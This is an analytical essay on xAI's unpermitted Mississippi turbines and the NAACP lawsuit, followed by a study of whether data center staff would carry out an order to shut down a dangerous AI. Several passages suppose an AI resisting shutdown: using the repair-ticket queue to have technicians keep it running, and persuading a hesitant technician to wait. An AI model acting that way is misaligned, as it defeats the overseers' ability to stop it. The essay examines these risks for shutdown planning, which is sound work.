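In July 2025, xAI told the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) that it wanted to use portable turbines until it had a permit for a permanent plant. MDEQ replied four days later that the turbines needed no permit if each one remained on its trailer, which made it "mobile", and stayed for less than 12 months, which made it "temporary". MDEQ also implored xAI to keep pollution down.

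Opponents say federal law has no such exemption. Lawyers for the NAACP argue that the rule MDEQ relied on covers much smaller generators, and that the federal definition of a stationary turbine includes one mounted on a vehicle (Rozier, 2026, *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines*). In January 2026 the EPA backed their reading in a new rule, stating that the agency had always treated even portable turbines as stationary sources.

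Nearly two weeks later, thermal drone images showed 15 turbines running without permits, according to *'A different set of rules'*, an investigation by the nonprofit newsroom Floodlight. MDEQ told Floodlight that the EPA's rule left such decisions to the states and didn't change MDEQ's. The EPA referred questions about permits to local authorities. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the EPA, said he would have expected at least a stop-work order by then.

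The plant grew as objections to it accumulated. In a letter to Musk, House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) used court exhibits to trace the number of turbines. The table lists those figures, and later ones from the state and the company, alongside the main legal steps.

| Date | Legal step | Temporary turbines on site |
|---|---|---|
| Late July 2025 | MDEQ tells xAI it needs no permit | None |
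| End of August 2025 | | 18 |
| January 15, 2026 | EPA issues its rule | 27 |
| February 13, 2026 | NAACP gives notice that it will sue | 27 |
| April 14, 2026 | NAACP sues | At least 27 |
| May 6, 2026 | NAACP asks for an injunction before trial | 57 by May 9 |
| July 30, 2026 | MDEQ and the company agree on a timetable for removal | 69 |
| August 31, 2026 | | 58 still available, after the company shut down 11 |

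Not every turbine on site was running. In October 2025, for example, thermal images showed at least nine of the 18 in operation. But the plant's capacity grew from about 495 megawatts in February to at least 1,445 by July, according to the company's figures. Rozier reports that when the number of turbines reached 46 in May, MDEQ said xAI didn't have to tell it about new ones. Asked whether there was any limit, the agency said it was "evaluating the situation".

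#### The federal government steps in

The court set a hearing for August 24, more than three months after the NAACP made its request. In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case as a plaintiff in order to end it. In its filing, the department accused the NAACP of trying to "shut off the power supply" for AI that supports military operations. In an attached statement, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that Grok, xAI's model, had helped US forces send more than 2,000 munitions to 2,000 targets within 96 hours, and that it was one of only three leading commercial models suited to critical work on classified networks.

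Mississippi took the same side, warning that a shutdown would disrupt its economy. Governor Tate Reeves urged federal intervention to protect "vital state and national interests", according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026).

The Justice Department argued that enforcing federal law is the executive branch's job. The Clean Air Act lets the government join a citizen's lawsuit at any time, and the department argued that the power to join must include the power to dismiss the suit. If the court had agreed, the government could have blocked any citizen's lawsuit to stop the turbines, whatever its merits.

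In October, Judge Debra Brown let the Trump administration join the NAACP's lawsuit against xAI but denied its request to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law (Lin, 2026, *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI*).

The government had already taken its request to join the case to a federal appeals court and asked for the lawsuit to be paused. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026), on a site that tracks the litigation, describes the brief xAI filed in support. On October 23 the government asked Brown to declare that the suit can't proceed over its objection, according to Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026).

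#### The agreement with the state

Only one official order led to turbines shutting down, and it was negotiated with their owner. Under the July 30 agreement, the company had to begin retiring the temporary turbines on August 18. Most must stop by April 2027 and the last by July 14, 2027. MDEQ let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit it had set as a condition of the exemption, three of them by up to five months. The agreement attributes the extension to supply problems that delayed the 41 permanent turbines, and MDEQ declined to explain further.

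SpaceXAI, as the business is now called, says it is quickly removing the turbines as permitted ones replace them, adding pollution controls, and spending millions of dollars on sound walls and quieter machines. According to Memphis Flyer's *Environmental Groups Call Out SpaceXAI and MDEQ Over Agreed Order*, the company says monitoring shows that local air meets or exceeds EPA standards. MDEQ maintains that the temporary turbines comply with state rules.

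The Southern Environmental Law Center, which with Earthjustice represents the NAACP, told the Memphis Flyer that the two sides had negotiated in secret, without nearby residents. It said the agreement reversed the company's promise to run the turbines for only a year.

As Bennett reports, the company announced the first 11 shutdowns itself, on social media. The control-room operators were presumably following their employer's schedule.

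#### The October 30 ruling

On October 30, 2026, Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. The company had argued that the turbines were exempt because they were mobile, that the NAACP had no right to sue and that lawsuits of this kind are unconstitutional. It also said it had relied on MDEQ's view. Brown found that MDEQ had "fairly notified" xAI of its position, but that the court didn't have to follow that position (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She wrote that the plant isn't a mobile source under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted.

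The ruling removed xAI's main defense. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling didn't decide whether the company broke the law. It also didn't order anyone to turn off a turbine.

The threat of penalties hasn't stopped them either. The maximum is $124,426 a day per violation. If the court counted each of the 69 turbines as one violation, the maximum would be about $8.6 million a day, roughly what Anthropic pays SpaceX for five hours of computing. The court could count more violations or impose far less than the maximum. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats warn Musk that a future administration could bring its own case within five years, but that would be too late to affect the temporary turbines.

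By the time of the ruling, the crew had received no order to stop the whole plant, so none of this tested whether they would obey one. The state regulator thought the turbines were legal, the federal government wanted them to run, and the court had not decided the main question.

*Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page on the case by the NAACP's lawyers at Earthjustice, still lists a halt to the unpermitted turbines among the NAACP's demands to the court. That demand matters less with each temporary turbine the company retires. The 41 permanent turbines have permits, so a court that stopped the temporary ones for lack of a permit would have no reason to stop their replacements.

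## What workers do when an order is doubtful or orders conflict

A hardware technician at a data center typically starts a shift by opening a queue of work tickets, each of which identifies a piece of equipment and a job, such as replacing a network cable or restarting a server. The technician does the job, closes the ticket and takes the next one. Tickets may come from a colleague, a customer or a monitoring program, and for routine work the source makes little difference. Few of the instructions that data center workers follow come from a judge or a regulator.

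### Tickets from software

Software already fills in some of these tickets. In *Operating GPU Data Centers at Scale*, Sullivan describes how companies that rent out AI chips are automating the steps between an alert and a repair. The software collects diagnostic data from several systems and adds it to the ticket, so the technician starts with an account of the problem. Sullivan works for Itential, which sells such software.

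Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes an AI tool, built on an Nvidia model, that works out the cause of an alarm and recommends what to do. Its makers also want it to prevent unnecessary trips to the equipment, so its diagnosis could affect whether anyone goes to look. According to Uptime Institute, the data center software company Nlyte expects its own AI assistant to recommend actions eventually.

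Meta may use AI tools to give entry-level workers instructions in real time, according to iPhone in Canada's *Meta is Looking to Replace Data Centre Workers with Robots* (2026), which relies on WIRED's reporting. Novara Media reports that one worker complained the company wants "smart hands" who do what the AI tells them. In its job posting *Senior Data Center Operations Technician*, SpaceXAI asks for people who are "great at following directions" and makes them responsible for how quickly the company detects and repairs faults. A deliberate shutdown would look like a failure by that measure.

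A false ticket to open a large breaker would have to get past the engineer who writes the script and the manager who approves it. Tickets for server work usually get much less scrutiny. Four false ones might be enough to switch off a small tenant's four racks, but switching off a large campus would take thousands, which somebody would notice.

Tickets are probably more useful for keeping an AI running than for stopping it. An AI system that gained access to the ticket queue could request repairs in the usual way, and the technicians would have no obvious reason to refuse. They could be keeping the system running without having agreed to.

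### Nurses who took orders by phone

The experiment that most resembles a doubtful order on a night shift is a hospital study that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966. A researcher calling himself Dr. Smith telephoned 22 nurses on night duty, none of whom had met him. He told each nurse to give a patient 20 milligrams of a drug called Astroten, although the label on the box listed 10 milligrams as the daily maximum. He said he was in a desperate hurry and would sign the form when he arrived in about ten minutes.

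Hospital rules forbade nurses to give drugs on a telephone order, and Astroten, which was really a harmless placebo, wasn't on the ward's stock list. But 21 of the 22 nurses set out to give it, and a hidden observer stopped them. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, only one nurse questioned who the caller was. About half of the 21 hadn't noticed the overdose, and the others assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe. The nurses also said that doctors often gave orders by phone and got annoyed when a nurse refused.

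The researchers described the same situation to 33 nurses and student nurses at another hospital, and 31 said they would refuse. Most of this second group were students, so the two groups weren't equivalent, but the gap between what the second group said and what the first group did is a reason to distrust any survey of technicians about whose shutdown order they would follow.

Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson got nearly the opposite result in 1977. They telephoned 18 nurses, used the name of a real doctor at the hospital and ordered an overdose of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well. The nurses were free to talk to colleagues, and only two prepared to give the overdose.

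Such a large difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few nurses. But Rank and Jacobson changed three things at once, so nobody can tell how much of the drop came from the familiar drug, the known doctor or the colleagues. A 1995 study by Krackow and Blass found that nurses who refused an order felt more personally responsible than those who complied, according to JoVE, a publisher of scientific videos and articles.

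More recent results fall in between. In a 2020 simulation, an actor playing a senior doctor gave 48 emergency teams an incorrect drug order, and 24 teams followed it. Simply Psychology considers this simulation the most trustworthy evidence on the question. In 2022, 38 of 59 students directly challenged an anesthesiologist who kept failing to insert a breathing tube into a mannequin.

Nurses often check orders in pairs but skip the second check when they are busy, according to *A grounded theory of the implementation of medical orders by clinical nurses*. Data center crews that rely on two-person switching could easily develop the same habit.

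### Milgram's experiments and their critics

Stanley Milgram ran more famous experiments in 1961 and 1962 and varied the conditions much more. A participant, the "teacher", read word pairs to a "learner" and gave him an electric shock for each mistake, rising to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him to go on.

Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, combined 21 versions of the experiment with 740 participants. Overall, 43.6% went all the way to 450 volts, but the rate depended heavily on the version. These are the versions most relevant to a data center:

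| Version | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the participant reads the words | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Standard version: the experimenter is in the room and the learner cries out from another | 25 of 40 (62.5%) |
| The learner is in the same room | 16 of 40 (40%) |
| The experimenter leaves recorded instructions and a phone number | 15 of 40 (37.5%) |
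| The experimenter leaves, but the participant can phone him | 9 of 40 (22.5%) |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| Two other "teachers" refuse to go on | 4 of 40 (10%) |

In one further version, the experimenter told participants to stop while the learner urged them to continue. All 20 stopped.

Modern researchers usually end the experiment at 150 volts for ethical reasons. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a review of replications, reports that 70% of participants in Jerry Burger's version were ready to continue past that point, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's, a difference that could be due to chance. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that 36 of 40 people went to 150 volts in the condition closest to Milgram's.

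Burger's results cast some doubt on the last row of the table. His participants obeyed just as often after they saw someone refuse, although they saw only one person refuse, while Milgram's saw two.

Researchers disagree more about the explanation for the percentages than about the percentages themselves. Haslam and Reicher (2012; a different Haslam), in *Contesting the “Nature” Of Conformity*, argue that people obey an authority because they identify with it and believe in its cause, rather than blindly. *Shock Treatment* describes a first test of this idea, in which people read about Milgram's versions and estimated how far each would make them identify with the experimenter or with the learner. Obedience had been higher in the versions where they expected to identify more with the experimenter. That test relied on guesses made decades later, and direct experiments have given mixed results.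 Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022), in *Engaged followership and toxic science*, told participants in an online version that they were helping either neuroscience or social science. The neuroscience group continued for longer in two studies but not in a third.

Another critique, *Manufacturing Pessimism* (2026), accepts that the situation influenced people but argues that Milgram adjusted his procedure to produce high obedience and reported the results selectively.

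Even people with military training don't obey automatically. *Neuro-cognitive specificities in prosocial disobedience* reports an experiment in which all 53 officer cadets refused at least one order to give a shock, though they refused less often than civilians had in earlier research.

### From the hospital to the control room

The nurses in Hofling's study were used to taking orders by phone, whereas data center technicians are used to getting theirs as tickets. Technicians would probably be more suspicious of a strange phone call ordering them to shut down a data hall than the nurses were of their call, but a plausible ticket might not raise that suspicion. The nurses who never noticed the overdose were following a familiar routine, and a technician with 30 tickets to close before morning could miss a mistake in the same way.

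Rank and Jacobson's experiment is probably a better guide to orders about power equipment. A critical facilities technician knows what will happen if both power paths are open, just as the nurses knew Valium. A control-room operator with ten years of experience knows the turbines at least as well. Both can usually call someone, although a technician may be alone on shift.

The laboratory results apply less directly to data centers, where doing nothing can be the harmful choice. Milgram's participants had to keep pressing switches to do harm, and most stopped when the experimenters disagreed. A technician who is similarly reluctant to act when orders conflict would leave the servers running, even if the AI on them is the danger.

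Distance would also help an employer that wanted its staff to keep a dangerous system running. The people being harmed would be far away, and the technicians would only be maintaining the equipment while software caused the harm. Participants in Milgram's experiments obeyed most when someone else gave the shocks. No one has run this experiment in a data center, so these are analogies, but most of them suggest that staff would be more likely to obey an order to carry on than an order to shut down.

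### Fake callers and persuasive AI

The nurses had no way of knowing whether the doctor on the phone was real. Technology has since made it easier to impersonate someone a worker knows. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with convincing fakes of the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. The money was gone before the company found out. A false shutdown order would be obvious within minutes, but a fake order to ignore an alarm or restore the power might go unnoticed for longer.

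An AI system might not need to pretend to be anyone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, who chatted by text with either an AI or a human trying to persuade them. In the first experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

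The debaters then had eight hours of coaching, in which they could see what the AI would have written in their place, but they still lost. They matched the AI only when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. The number of factual claims it made predicted its success better than the number of accurate claims.

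The last experiment tested behavior by letting people give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence, and the AI increased it by about 21 pence.

Giving away pennies is very different from opening a breaker, and the participants had no manager, no written procedure and little to lose. The AI's advantage was also somewhat smaller among people who knew more about the issue, and technicians know their equipment. The shift in opinion faded too, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but that would matter little in an emergency, when the effect might need to last only ten minutes. An AI trying to stay on would also have the easier task, since it would only have to persuade a hesitant technician to wait.

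Companies can protect themselves by calling back on a number they already have, or by requiring two people to confirm an unusual order. Such checks also hold up real orders. Suppose a site could expect one genuine emergency call from an unfamiliar official in a century, and ten hoaxes. Before anyone checks, the chance that a given call is genuine is 1 in 11. If a callback confirms 90% of genuine calls and 5% of hoaxes, then

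0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 10 × 0.05) ≈ 64%

of confirmed calls would be genuine. A second, independent check of the same quality would raise this to about 97%, but the two checks together would reject 19% of the genuine calls. These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. The rarer genuine shutdown orders are, the more reason a careful technician has to doubt one.

### Refusing an order

Many industrial employers give every worker "stop-work authority", the right to halt a job that looks unsafe. A technician can use it when a colleague is about to open the wrong cabinet. But it applies only to the job, and pausing a switching job leaves the computers on.

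US law also protects some refusals. According to OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work*, the worker must genuinely believe there is an imminent danger, and a reasonable person must agree that it could cause death or serious injury. There must be no time for an inspection, and the worker must have asked the employer to fix the problem where possible. Workers should stay on site until the employer tells them to leave, and they have 30 days to complain of retaliation.

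That right concerns dangers to the workers themselves. The US Supreme Court upheld it in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), noting that it lets employees avoid conditions that threaten "their own safety". It would cover a technician who refused to work inside a live electrical panel, but not one who refused to keep a data hall running because its AI was attacking a hospital.

Some transportation workers have broader rights. According to OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks*, seamen and truck drivers can refuse certain work that endangers the public, and railroad workers can refuse to authorize the use of equipment that poses an imminent danger. Several other federal laws protect people who refuse to violate them. One of these laws would protect a data center technician only if the task fell within the law's subject.

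State law can protect a worker who refuses an employer's order to commit a crime. Michael Hauck, a deckhand in Texas, said he was fired for refusing to illegally pump a boat's bilges into the water. In *Sabine Pilot Service Inc. v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court ruled that an employer can't fire someone solely for refusing to commit an act that carries criminal penalties. The employee has to prove that there was no other reason. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, later applied this limit to a hotel employee who said she lost her job for refusing to procure prostitutes for a guest, ruling that she wasn't protected if the hotel also had a legitimate reason to fire her.

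At Abilene, this rule might protect an operator who refused to restart a generator because doing so would criminally violate a court order, but not one who shut a generator down on their own initiative. All of these laws give people a right not to do something, but none gives workers a general right to switch off their employer's equipment.

These rights help contract workers less, because the client can still bar them from the site. A contract technician who refused an order might win a case months later but have no access to the switchgear when it mattered.

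### Strikes and walkouts

Federal labor law generally protects private employees who walk out together over pay or conditions, but it doesn't protect sabotage. In *Glacier Northwest v. Teamsters* (2023), a case about drivers who left wet concrete in their trucks, the Supreme Court held that strikers must take reasonable precautions to protect the employer's property from imminent danger. Control-room operators who walked away from running turbines might therefore lose their protection. Handing the controls to a manager first would be legally safer and would keep the power on.

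Managers can run a power system without its usual workers for some time. In July 2012, Con Edison, which supplies New York City, locked out more than 8,000 union workers in a contract dispute. Supervisors and other managers kept the electricity flowing for almost four weeks until the two sides settled.

Labor disputes around AI companies have mostly involved people who don't run the power equipment. In September 2026, about 14,000 guards at the California offices of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google authorized a strike, according to The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026). The vote allows union leaders to call a strike but doesn't start one. The guards' employers include Allied Universal and Securitas, so a similar dispute could spread to guards at data centers. It would leave the servers running but might delay people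 who need to get in.

Construction unions have reasons to cooperate with AI companies. Labor Notes' *On Data Centers, Construction Unions Inch Toward Compromise* (2026) reports that a federation of 14 building trades signed agreements with Meta, BlackRock and OpenAI to pay for apprenticeships and increase union hiring. Many members interviewed for the article were unhappy with conditions on data center projects. Two electrical workers used pseudonyms because their union's officers didn't want them to criticize the projects in public. A union that depends on AI companies for jobs may be slow to support electricians who refuse work, though its members can be angrier about the projects than its leaders are.

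### Two orders at 2 a.m.

Suppose a state official arrives at the gate of a large campus at 2 a.m. with two police officers. The official says that an AI system on the site is disrupting hospitals and that the crew must cut the power to one building now. The technician on duty calls the employer's night manager, who says to leave everything on until the company's lawyers have looked into it. There is no fire, and the official has no court order.

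The technician's training inclines them to follow the manager. If there is no written procedure for shutting down a whole building, the technician is trained to call a supervisor and wait.

Under the contract, the technician takes orders from the employer, and could be fired for obeying the official instead. If the warning turned out to be wrong, obeying the official could also cost the company millions of dollars.

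The law is less clear, but it probably favors the manager too. Without a fire or a court order, most state officials have no general power to direct a private company's technician. A sensible technician would still avoid obstructing the police, and might ask the official to put the order in writing and speak to the manager directly.

The obedience experiments suggest the official has a better chance of being obeyed. The official is in the room and the manager is on the phone, and Milgram's participants obeyed much less when the experimenter was out of the room. If Haslam and Reicher are right, it also matters whether the technician feels closer to the company or to the patients. A technician with a relative in one of the hospitals might open the breakers. A second technician who agreed with the official could make that easier. But when Milgram's two experimenters disagreed, most participants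 stopped, and a technician who did the same would leave the servers on.

The most likely outcome is therefore a delay, with more phone calls while the power stays on. The official could improve the odds of a shutdown by bringing a court order and an engineer who knows the switchgear. The company could do more by deciding in advance who may order a shutdown and how the crew should check that the order is real.

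At a site with several companies, the conflicting orders could just as easily come from two employers. If OpenAI asked for a shutdown at Abilene and Oracle said no, an Oracle technician would have even less reason to side with OpenAI, because it wouldn't have the police at the gate.

The prediction changes if the power is already off. Suppose a fault has cut power to the building, the official tells the crew to leave it off, and the manager wants it back on. Restoring power requires several people to follow a script of deliberate steps, and a worried technician could refuse at any step. If the crew waited, the AI would stay off, at least until the manager found someone else to close the breakers.
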